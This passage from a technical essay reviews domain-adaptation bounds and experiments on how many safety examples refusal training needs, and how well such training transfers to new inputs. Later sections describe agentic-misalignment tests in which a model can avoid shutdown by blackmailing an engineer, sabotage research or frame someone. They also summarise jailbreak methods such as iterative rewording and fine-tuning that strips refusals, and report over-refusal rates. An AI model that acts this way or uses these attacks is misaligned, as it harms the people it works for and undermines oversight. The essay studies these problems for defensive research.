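Their example uses the product-review classifiers, for which v is 1,601, and sets A to 0.715, the estimated distance between DVD reviews and clothing reviews. These values give a K of about 3,130. The table applies them to 5,000 source examples.

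| Target examples | α* | Weight of one target example relative to one source example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 5.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 3,130 or more | 1 | source ignored |

With 100 target examples, the formula weights each one only 2.3 times as heavily as a source example. A larger weight would reduce the bias, but the result would depend too much on which 100 prompts the developer happened to have.

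Above 3,130 target examples, the developer should ignore the source data, even if the supply is unlimited. The target examples are then enough to determine the model so well that any source data would add more bias than it removes in imprecision. The threshold depends strongly on the gap. Reviews of kitchen equipment are closer to those of clothing (0.336), and the threshold for them rises to about 14,200.

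Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, below which there is too little source data to be worth using. Their formula doesn't produce this threshold, because α* is below 1 whenever m<sub>T</sub> is below K, however little source data there is. With 100 target examples and one source example, α* is 0.992, but the source example still counts 0.82 times as much as each target example. The source has little total weight in such cases only because it has few examples.

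The formula did reasonably well on real reviews. With clothing as the target, the values of α that minimized a simplified bound also gave low test error, and the best α rose with the number of target reviews.

### Why the numbers don't transfer to language models

Even for product reviews, the threshold of 3,130 is less reliable than it looks, because it omits constants and logarithms. Including them, with 5,000 source examples and δ = 0.05, raises the threshold to roughly 340,000. The full bound is also far too loose to be informative. With 100 target examples and the recommended weight, its last two terms add up to about 11.

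In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier version of the work, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues say the VC dimension is too large to be a useful measure of complexity and replace it with a constant, 1,600. They note that they could put each curve's minimum wherever they liked by choosing a different constant for it, so they use the same one for every curve. The bound therefore explains the shape of the trade-off, but the position of the threshold depends on a number that the theory doesn't supply.

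The problem is much worse for a language model. If a model with a billion parameters had a VC dimension of one billion, K would be about two billion, and the formula would give target and source examples almost exactly equal weight. But the simplified bound on the error rate would exceed 400. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no reason to prefer one weight over another.

Measures of complexity other than the VC dimension might give more sensible numbers. Redko and colleagues survey two families of bounds that use such measures. One uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the given inputs. The other, PAC-Bayes, uses a measure of how far training moves from a preference among models chosen before seeing the data.

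The simplest bound of the second kind shows what could change. Before seeing any safety examples, assign each rule h a prior probability P(h). If training finds a rule that makes no errors on n independent target examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

This is because a rule with error rate ε gets all n examples right by luck with probability at most e<sup>−nε</sup>. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all rules whose error rates exceed their limits.

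A rule with a prior probability of one in 100 needs 152 examples to guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence, and one with a prior probability of one in a million needs 336. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 220 billion examples if all settings of those parameters were equally probable.

Pretraining and earlier safety training plausibly make some rules far more likely than others. "Refuse harmful requests in any format" reuses distinctions the model already has, while "refuse these 50 word problems and answer the rest" requires memorizing a list. If the first rule starts with a reasonable prior probability, P(h), a few hundred examples could be enough to establish it. But nobody knows how to calculate P(h) for a large language model's behaviour, so the formula can be used to explain why a small set could work, but not to predict how small it can be.

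### How source and target examples can complement each other

*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* uses a "transfer exponent", ρ, to work out how many target examples would be as useful as the source data. If a model's source error exceeds the best achievable by ε, its target error exceeds the best by at most about ε<sup>1/ρ</sup>. Ignoring noise, constants and the complexity of the class, n source examples are then as useful as n<sup>1/ρ</sup> target examples. For example, 5,000 source examples are as useful as 5,000 target examples when ρ is 1, but only 71 when ρ is 2 and 17 when ρ is 3.

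The paper proves that, for a given exponent ρ, no method can guarantee much better results than using the more informative dataset alone. With ρ = 2, the 5,000 source examples would add little to the tutor's 100 target examples. But the developer doesn't know ρ, and testing two models, one trained on each dataset, on held-out target data can be too imprecise to show which is better. The paper's method avoids choosing between the datasets by considering only models that do nearly as well as possible on the target examples, then picking the one with the lowest source error.

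In the two-rule example, ρ is infinite because "refuse if plain" has no source error but gets 10% of the target wrong. By this measure the plain refusals are worthless, which seems too harsh. A follow-up paper, *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024), explains why by distinguishing two regimes. In the weak regime, combining the datasets gives no better rate than using the more useful one alone. In the strong regime, each dataset supplies what the other lacks. For example, a few target examples can rule out models that rely on a misleading feature, such as the background colour in photographs, and the large source dataset can then be used to choose among the rest.

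Refusals may well belong to the strong regime. Suppose the model could learn any of 500 definitions of "harmful", only one of them correct, and could apply it either to every format or to plain sentences only. Suppose each wrong definition mishandles 10% of harmful requests, whatever their format. A developer who had only word problems would need 88 of them to rule out all 499 wrong definitions with 95% confidence. The 5,000 plain refusals can rule out those definitions instead. They can't show whether the model applies its definition to word problems, but a single refused word problem can.

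This deliberately simple example assumes that the model treats the definition of harm and its scope as separate, and that training finds a rule that fits all the data. Under those assumptions, the number of matched examples needed depends on what the ordinary safety data leave undetermined, not on how hard it is to learn refusal from scratch.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that the usual ways of combining datasets can lose this advantage. When labels are noisy, pooling can be suboptimal in both regimes. Training on the source and then fine-tuning on the target is optimal in the weak regime if the same model is best for both, but can otherwise be suboptimal in either regime. The methods they prove to be nearly optimal in both regimes are mostly theoretical.

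### Three limits on rewritten examples

All these results assume that the target examples come from the target distribution, but rewritten safety data come from a third distribution, which depends on the original requests and on the tendencies of the rewriting model.

Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to several sources, none of which has to be the target. Let A<sub>S</sub> be the gap between the ordinary safety data and the target, and A<sub>R</sub> the gap for the rewritten data. If the rewritten data have weight α, the bias term becomes

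2(αA<sub>R</sub> + (1 − α)A<sub>S</sub>) = 2A<sub>R</sub> + 2(1 − α)(A<sub>S</sub> − A<sub>R</sub>).

The first part, 2A<sub>R</sub>, does not depend on the weight or the number of rewrites. It is 0.4 if rewriting reduces the gap from 0.715 to 0.2. The second part has the same form as before, with the difference between the two gaps in place of A. In the earlier example, the threshold for ignoring the ordinary data would rise from 3,130 to about 6,040. Imperfect rewrites should therefore get less weight than real user requests, and the ordinary data remain useful up to a larger number of rewrites.

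The sampling term also assumes that the examples are independent, and twenty rewrites of one request are not. They share its topic, its intent and probably its refusal. If the losses on two rewrites of the same request have correlation r, then n rewrites, c from each request, are worth about

n/(1 + (c − 1)r)

independent examples. Take 50 requests with 20 rewrites each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 rewrites are worth 95 independent examples. Producing 100 rewrites of each request increases the total to 5,000 but the effective number only to 99, and it can never exceed 100. Rewriting 1,000 different requests once would be far more useful. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and it should be lower if each rewrite of a request uses a different format.

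A small set can also miss some formats entirely. If users send harmful requests in 100 equally common formats, a random set of n examples misses 0.99<sup>n</sup> of the formats on average, which is about 37% with 100 examples and 0.7% with 500. With 500 examples, the chance of missing at least one format is still nearly 50%. Rare formats are much more likely to be missed. A format that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests would be absent from 61% of random sets of 500.

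A developer who writes the 500 examples can make sure they cover all 100 formats by writing five refusals in each. But with 11 types of harm in each format, there are 1,100 combinations, and 500 examples can include fewer than half of them. A set this small can be enough for all of them only if the model combines what it learns about formats with what it learns about harm, as in the example with 500 definitions.

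### Experiments with a few hundred examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) provides several of the early results on set size. The researchers took models that had only been pretrained, including LLaMA 7B, and trained them on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Trained without safety examples, LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed. For example, accuracy on everyday physical reasoning was 79.65% without safety data and 79.33% with 2,000 examples.

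Over-refusal was the main cost. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that looked harmful.

Bianchi and colleagues also found an early sign that coverage matters. They rewrote questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. A half-and-half mixture did about as well as instructions alone, which suggests that including the instruction format mattered more than the number of examples in it.

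Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated this kind of experiment with Llama 2 7B. They compared three ways of choosing examples from the safety set by Bianchi and colleagues: at random, evenly across types of harm, and evenly across types of harm with only explicit refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful requests, including attacks on the model's safeguards. They estimate the rate at 58% without safety data.

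| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Random | Even across types of harm | Even, explicit refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Most of the improvement comes before 250 examples. Going from 50 to 250 random examples lowers the rate by 36 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by less than two. Over-refusal rose noticeably with the size of the set, so the last few hundred examples brought little safety at a growing cost. (The abstract describes the smallest effective additions as 0.05% of the data, but 100 examples out of 20,000 are 0.5%.)

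Spreading the examples evenly made only a small difference, often within the variation between runs. The coverage calculation suggests that it had little to add. If the 14 types of harm in the taxonomy behind these labels were equally common, 50 random examples would miss only about 2.5% of them on average. Spreading examples evenly should help more with 100 formats or with very rare types of harm, but this experiment didn't test either. Choosing explicit refusals had a larger effect. Some of the other "safe" responses in the dataset answer harmless requests or discuss a sensitive topic without refusing, so they provide less evidence about when to refuse.

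Neither experiment identifies a number of training examples that would be enough for every test. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) retested the recipe from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* on different prompts and got much worse results.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* reports harmful responses to 60–73% of the prompts after fine-tuning with 100 to 1,000 safety examples. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, so the differences between set sizes mean little, but even the lowest percentage is far above the rates in the table.

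Results for reasoning models suggest the same conclusion. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three 7-billion-parameter models trained on different safety sets. It tests them on harmful requests as written, persuasive rewordings, and requests that a second model revises until one succeeds.

| Safety set | Examples | As written | Persuasive rewording | Repeated revision | Over-refusal |
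|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 42% | 34% |
| RealSafe | 15,000 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 36% |
| The paper's own set | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% |

For requests as written, 1,000 examples were plenty. For reworded requests, the set of 15,000 did much better than one set of 1,000 but only slightly better than the other, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The low over-refusal figure warrants some caution because the paper also describes a training mixture containing 100 harmless queries from the over-refusal test.

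Careful selection can shrink a large set considerably. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 40,000 safety examples lowered harmful-response rates from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and 700 selected examples did about as well. Two other selection methods needed 5,616 and 21,566 examples for similar results. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that a quarter to half of its attack examples usually worked as well as the full set. Both papers selected from a larger pool, though, and a developer who starts with only 700 examples can't pick the best 700 out of 40,000.

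### How can one example restore refusals?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on 100 harmful examples, which removed most of their refusals. They then trained each model for ten epochs on a single safety example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" followed by a short refusal.

| Model | Harmful responses before fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
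|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Refusals also returned in models fine-tuned on harmless tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy on those tasks. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples because the API required at least that many.

A selection procedure chose the one example from 256 candidates, so the method used more data than "one example" suggests. The choice of example affected the results somewhat. Llama-2's harmful-response rate was at most 0.3% with each of three general refusals, but with refusals about particular types of harm it ranged from 0.6% for illegal activity to 16.4% for malware.

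Coverage can't explain this result, since one question about security checks doesn't cover violence or fraud. The models must have kept most of what they had learned about refusing, and the example led them to use it again. That fits the probe experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests internally.

Zhang and colleagues found further support in the gradients. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped strongly with those for the whole safety set of 256 refusals, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 out of 1, so one refusal pushes the weights in much the same way as the full set. The single refusal's directions were also nearly opposite to those for harmful examples.

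They also report that the 20 strongest components of a refusal's gradient were enough to restore safety, and they describe safety as having an "intrinsic dimension" below 20. This 20 can't replace the 1,601 in the formula for the best weight, which would lower the threshold for ignoring the source data from 3,130 to 39. The 1,601 is a VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a whole class of models, whereas the 20 components describe one update that the researchers had already computed from a refusal. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 components still involve about 160,000 numbers.

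The paper's convergence theorem has a similar limitation. It shows, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps needed to fit the safety example depends on an effective rank and not on the number of parameters. It doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to other requests.

More safety examples made the models worse at their tasks and barely improved safety. The repair came after fine-tuning and included no task examples, so longer safety training probably gave the models more opportunity to forget the task. The main results don't measure over-refusal, which is a risk when a model trains repeatedly on one refusal. The test requests were also mostly direct, like the training example, so the experiment doesn't show that one plain refusal would protect a model against requests in an unfamiliar format.

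Other evidence supports the idea that restoring refusals takes less data than teaching them. Pham and colleagues added random safety examples to the fine-tuning data of two versions of Llama 3, a base model and a chat model. Going from 50 to 100 examples lowered the average harm score by 14% for the base model (from 2.09 to 1.80 on a scale of 0 to 4) and by 35% for the chat model (from 1.28 to 0.83).

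Small sets have also worked for reasoning models. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), including 50 examples of reasoning about safety in the training data was enough to give a 7-billion-parameter model a low harmful-response rate without reducing its reasoning ability. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used only 30 different prompts to make a 3-billion-parameter model safer. Their method creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores the copies' responses, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. Because the responses keep changing, a prompt can provide new information many times, unlike a prompt paired with a fixed refusal. Latif and colleagues leave open how widely the improvement generalizes, and they used the same AI judge for training and evaluation.

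Learning the exact boundary between harmful and harmless requests seems to take more data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless and explain their reasoning, on random sets of different sizes. Accuracy improved up to about 5,000 examples, then levelled off. A matched set that only needs to restore refusals in a familiar format may need very few examples, but one that also teaches the model which alarming-sounding requests are harmless could need thousands.

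## Does safety learned on matched examples carry over to other inputs?

A few hundred rewritten refusals may cover a new format, but the developer has to choose that format before release. Users may write in a different one, change their habits over time, or look for a format the developer overlooked.

### What a guarantee for one target says about another

Suppose harmful requests come in several formats. Format g makes up a share p<sub>g</sub> of them, and model h has error e<sub>g</sub>(h) on it. The error on the whole target is

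R<sub>T</sub>(h) = Σ p<sub>g</sub> e<sub>g</sub>(h).

Matching lowers the error in the formats that the developer expects. If the developer expects the right formats but misjudges how common each one is, the effect on the overall error is limited. Moving 20% of requests from one format to another changes the overall error by at most 20 percentage points, and by much less if the model's error rates on the two formats are similar.

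A format that the developer didn't expect is more dangerous, because a low error on the expected target doesn't limit the error on the new format. Suppose the mathematics tutor has an error of 1% on harmful word problems, and the company later lets students paste in essays for feedback. If 30% of harmful requests then arrive inside essays, the overall error could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, prove a bound on target error with two terms. The first is the importance-weighted error on the source. The second, the "adaptivity gap", is how often the source's labelling rule would be wrong on the target. This gap replaces the joint error λ and can't be computed without target labels. The authors conclude that it is almost impossible to prepare a model for an arbitrary unknown shift without using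 target inputs as they arrive. Their method uses each new input to choose among several classifiers. If it were applied to refusals, hostile users would have some influence over which classifier is used on their requests.

### Minimising the worst error

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single guessed target with a set U of possible targets and trains for the worst of them:

minimise over h: max R<sub>T</sub>(h), over all T in U.

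If U contains every mixture of a fixed list of formats, the worst target is always a single format, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. The developer therefore doesn't need to forecast each format's share.

This protection raises the average error. Suppose a developer can write 1,000 refusals and expects 90% of harmful requests in format A and 10% in format B. Suppose also that the error in each format is 20 divided by the number of refusals written in it, and that nothing learned in one format helps with the other.

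| Refusals in A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error if the forecast is right | Average error if the shares are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 (same shares as the forecast) | 2.2% | 20% | 4.0% | 18.2% |
| 750 and 250 (lowest average) | 2.7% | 8% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| 500 and 500 (lowest worst case) | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The robust split lowers average performance by 0.8 points if the forecast is right and raises it by 3.5 points if the forecast is backwards. Copying the forecast shares exactly is a poor choice here even when the forecast is right, because the 100th refusal in format B reduces the error far more than the 900th in format A.

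The result depends heavily on which formats are in U. A developer might add a format C, perhaps requests in a home-made cipher, that needs ten times as many refusals to reach the same error. The robust solution then puts 833 of the 1,000 refusals into C, and the error rises to 24% in all three formats. If nobody ever uses the cipher, the developer has made the error in A and B six times higher for no benefit. Leaving C out keeps the error at 4% in A and B but gives no guarantee about the error in C.

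The objective should also cover harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero on every target distribution, so a developer who counts only harmful responses can end up with such a model.

A developer who can't list the formats can let U contain every distribution within some divergence of the training data. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Zhang and colleagues note that this amounts to giving each training example the weight

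e<sup>ℓ/τ</sup> / E[e<sup>ℓ/τ</sup>],

where ℓ is the example's loss and a smaller τ corresponds to a larger set. In the earlier example, exam-style requests make up 1% of the safety data, and the model mishandles all of them but no plain ones. With losses of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.25, each exam-style example gets a weight of about 36, so these examples carry 36% of the total weight. That is not far from the 50% they would get from true importance weights, and the developer needed no sample of the target.

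But like any reweighting, the method can't add a missing format, or distinguish "refuse if harmful" from "refuse if plain" when both rules fit the tutor's data perfectly. It can also reinforce wrong labels. If a request loses its harmful purpose when rewritten but is still labelled with a refusal, a model that rightly answers it has a high loss, and the weights push the model towards refusing.

Zhang and colleagues report one comparison, on rotated images of handwritten digits, in which reweighting by group raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.3%. That is a small gain on an easy task, and it is weak evidence about refusals.

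### Users who choose the target last

A hostile user chooses the inputs after training has finished, so the model's average error over some distribution of prompts matters less than whether the user can find any prompt that works. If 1% of the possible rewordings of a request get past the model, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. In the comparison of safety sets for reasoning models, one model answered none of the harmful requests as written, but answered 42% of them once a second model could keep revising the wording.

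In principle, robust optimisation can cover hostile users by letting U contain every distribution of prompts. But the worst of these distributions puts all its probability on the single worst prompt, and no training set can include every prompt someone might write. Protection against hostile users therefore depends on safe behaviour carrying over to inputs nobody anticipated.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

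Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question. It tests for a failure called agentic misalignment by having the model act as an agent, with tools and an assigned goal, in fictional scenarios that offer an unethical way to reach the goal. In one scenario, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and in the others it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The right behaviour is usually to carry on with the work honestly rather than to refuse. As in refusal training, though, training examples from one distribution have to produce good behaviour on another.

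Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour almost entirely on chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues blame the failures largely on this shortage of examples with tools. They think that where safety training gave the model too little guidance, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

They first tried to fix the problem with training data that matched the test. They generated thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, had Claude respond, kept the transcripts in which it behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried better responses to the same kind of scenario, and finally a dataset that looked quite different. In this "difficult advice" dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for guidance in an ordinary chat, and the model has no tools and nothing at stake.

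| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

So the advice data did as well as 28 times as much test-like data. It also did better on Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for misbehaviour in many other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve the results of this assessment. The model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

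A comparison of released models suggests the same thing, but it is weaker evidence because the models differ in size and in much of their other training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

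The failure to carry over resembles the tutor's problem. "Behave well" and "behave well in scenarios like these" fit the test-like training data equally well, and the test can't distinguish them because it contains the same kind of scenario. Matching the training data to the test therefore left behaviour on other inputs undetermined and made the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall, so they treat the assessment that nobody trained on as the better guide.

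### Better responses to the same prompts

Input similarity can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Both models trained on the same kind of scenario, and every response in both datasets avoided the unethical option. The responses that worked better came from a model that was given extra instructions, such as acting transparently and within established rules. The researchers removed these instructions before training the new model but kept the responses, which discussed why the unethical option was wrong.

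An experiment on the advice data isolates the same factor. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of misaligned behaviour was about 1% with that step and 19% without it, close to the untreated model's 22%. Skipping the prompt revision instead raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

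The bounds in the earlier sections don't account for this effect because they depend only on whether a response is right or wrong, and by that measure the two sets of test-like responses are equally good. Explaining a response may help by ruling out more of the competing rules. A transcript in which the model ignores an opportunity for blackmail is consistent with many rules, including one about a particular kind of email. If the response says that coercing someone with private information is wrong whatever the goal, fewer narrow rules would produce it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suggest that the advice data teach ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

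Training on documents used data even less like the test. The researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining, continued training it in the same style on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. A large version of this dataset lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is a single test with a different starting model, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents accounted for a reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the advantage from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

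Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. The fine-tuning inputs and their distance from the test were the same for both models, but the earlier training gave them different starting points. A model's starting point affects which of the rules that fit the fine-tuning data it is likely to learn.

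Surface similarity still made some difference. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, so these examples resembled the agentic test only superficially. Models trained on a mixture that included them improved faster on the test, by a small but significant amount. The theory predicts such a gain when the training data would otherwise lack the test's format.

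### Similar in which features?

A defender of the theory can reply that the advice data were close to the test in the features that determine the right response, even though they differed in layout, in the presence of tools and in who faced the dilemma. In both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and the right response depends on the same considerations.

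This is consistent with the theory, because the divergence D depends on how models disagree about prompts, not on how the prompts look. If every rule the model might plausibly learn treats "what should I do?" and "what should she do?" alike, changing one into the other adds nothing to the divergence. The joint error λ is probably small too, since the same model could both give good advice and behave well in the tests.

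The reply can explain any result, because a researcher can say afterward that whichever datasets transferred well were close to the test in the features that matter. To make a prediction, the researcher has to choose those features first. One could measure the distance from each candidate dataset to the test in the untrained model's activations and record the ranking before training. The results would support the reply if the advice data ranked closer to the test than the test-like scenarios did. That seems unlikely for any general-purpose measure, since the scenarios share the test's layout as well as its ethical content.

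Even that ranking wouldn't account for the effect of better responses, because changing the responses doesn't change the distances between prompts. A measure that included the responses might do better, but the developer would then be predicting from what the model is trained to do, rather than from the inputs alone.

Models also react to features that have no bearing on whether an action is wrong. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that another name detaches the model from the character that safety training taught it to play. So for this model, scenarios about an AI called Claude are further from the same scenarios with another name than a list of ethically relevant features would suggest.

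### Changing how training uses the same examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also improved behaviour on dissimilar inputs, without new data. They trained versions of three chat models without their built-in refusals. Each model had eight or nine billion parameters and was trained on about 7,400 prompts, every one paired with a safe and an unsafe response. The standard method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model.

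The method first ranks the examples by difficulty. An example is easy if the model's own answer to the prompt already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training then has three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

The table gives the harmful-response rate averaged over the three models and three sets of harmful requests, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI.

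| Training method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 84.9% |
| Standard, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% |
| Three stages with new references and growing pools | 9.9% |

A fixed easy-to-hard order by itself accounts for only about four of the 13.6 points gained by the full method. The growing pool does much better, but it changes more than the order. Let d be an example's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let t run from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The pool contains roughly the easiest √t of the examples, so an example joins at t = d², and from then on its chance of selection is proportional to 1/√t. Its total exposure, relative to the average, is

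∫ dt/√t, from d² to 1, = 2(1 − d).

The growing pool also reweights the examples, since the easiest appear about twice as often as average and the hardest almost never. These weights favour examples that are easy for the model rather than those that resemble the target. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the order and how much from the weights.

The test requests differed clearly from the training prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them apart, as in the distance estimates described earlier. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random training prompt, was between 0.964 and 0.998, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. AdvBench was the easiest set to distinguish from the training prompts, yet after training with the full method, all three models gave fewer harmful responses on it than on either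 of the other sets. Even standard training cut the average rate from 84.9% to 23.5%. Safety training can evidently transfer to inputs that a classifier easily distinguishes from the training prompts.

The researchers also divided the test requests by type of harm. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test requests.

| Type of harm, all three models together | Standard training | Full method |
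|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |

As Kumar and colleagues emphasise, the gain in percentage points was largest where the training data were thinnest, but the proportional reduction in harmful responses was nearly the same for rare types (75%) and common ones (73%). The model was still about 1.7 times as likely to give a harmful response to a rare type as to a common one, compared with 1.8 times after standard training. The new method therefore made refusals more reliable for both but did little to close the gap between them.

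Coverage alone may not explain that gap, because some types of request are harder to judge. Requests for professional advice from an unqualified source were rare in training and had a rate of 42.3% after standard training, but requests involving child sexual abuse were even rarer and had a rate of zero. The highest rate, 51.8%, was for requests that were not clearly harmful, even though these made up more than 10% of the training prompts.

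All the methods used essentially the same examples, so the divergence and λ were the same for each. On held-out examples from the training distribution, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the safe response rose by only one to three points, while the average harmful-response rate on the new requests fell by eight to 25 points. Models that look almost equally good on the source can therefore differ greatly on the target, as the two rules for the tutor did. The bound holds for all these models but doesn't predict which one a training method will produce.

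The models refused at most about 1% of harmless requests that looked harmful, so the improvement did not come from general caution. It also extended to hostile inputs. The average success rate across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, though an attacker would still have little difficulty at the lower rate. The smallest gain was on Llama-3-8B against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to refusals. In that case, the two training methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

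The result may not generalise far, because the starting models were chat models with their refusals removed. Removing refusals may leave much of a model's knowledge of harm intact, as harmless fine-tuning did in the probe experiments by Cao and colleagues. The safety training could then have restored an old behaviour, which takes less data than teaching a new one. When the researchers trained the original chat models instead, safety stayed the same or improved slightly, but those models already gave so few harmful responses that they had little room to improve.

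### How often does alignment training carry over?

Other recent results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Although the agents tuned their methods directly on public safety benchmarks, the best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. One difference from the test-like scenarios at Anthropic is that each method had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability. This resembles robust optimisation over a small set of targets, and a rule that works only for one benchmark's format would fail on the others.

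Success can also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training scenarios and to separate alignment benchmarks. The approach gave much weaker results with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room for improvement.

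Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is less optimistic than the advice experiment might suggest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they tried many variants of their datasets and highlighted the ones that worked unusually well. Their first attempt used 30 million tokens of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test, and the training barely carried over to the test.
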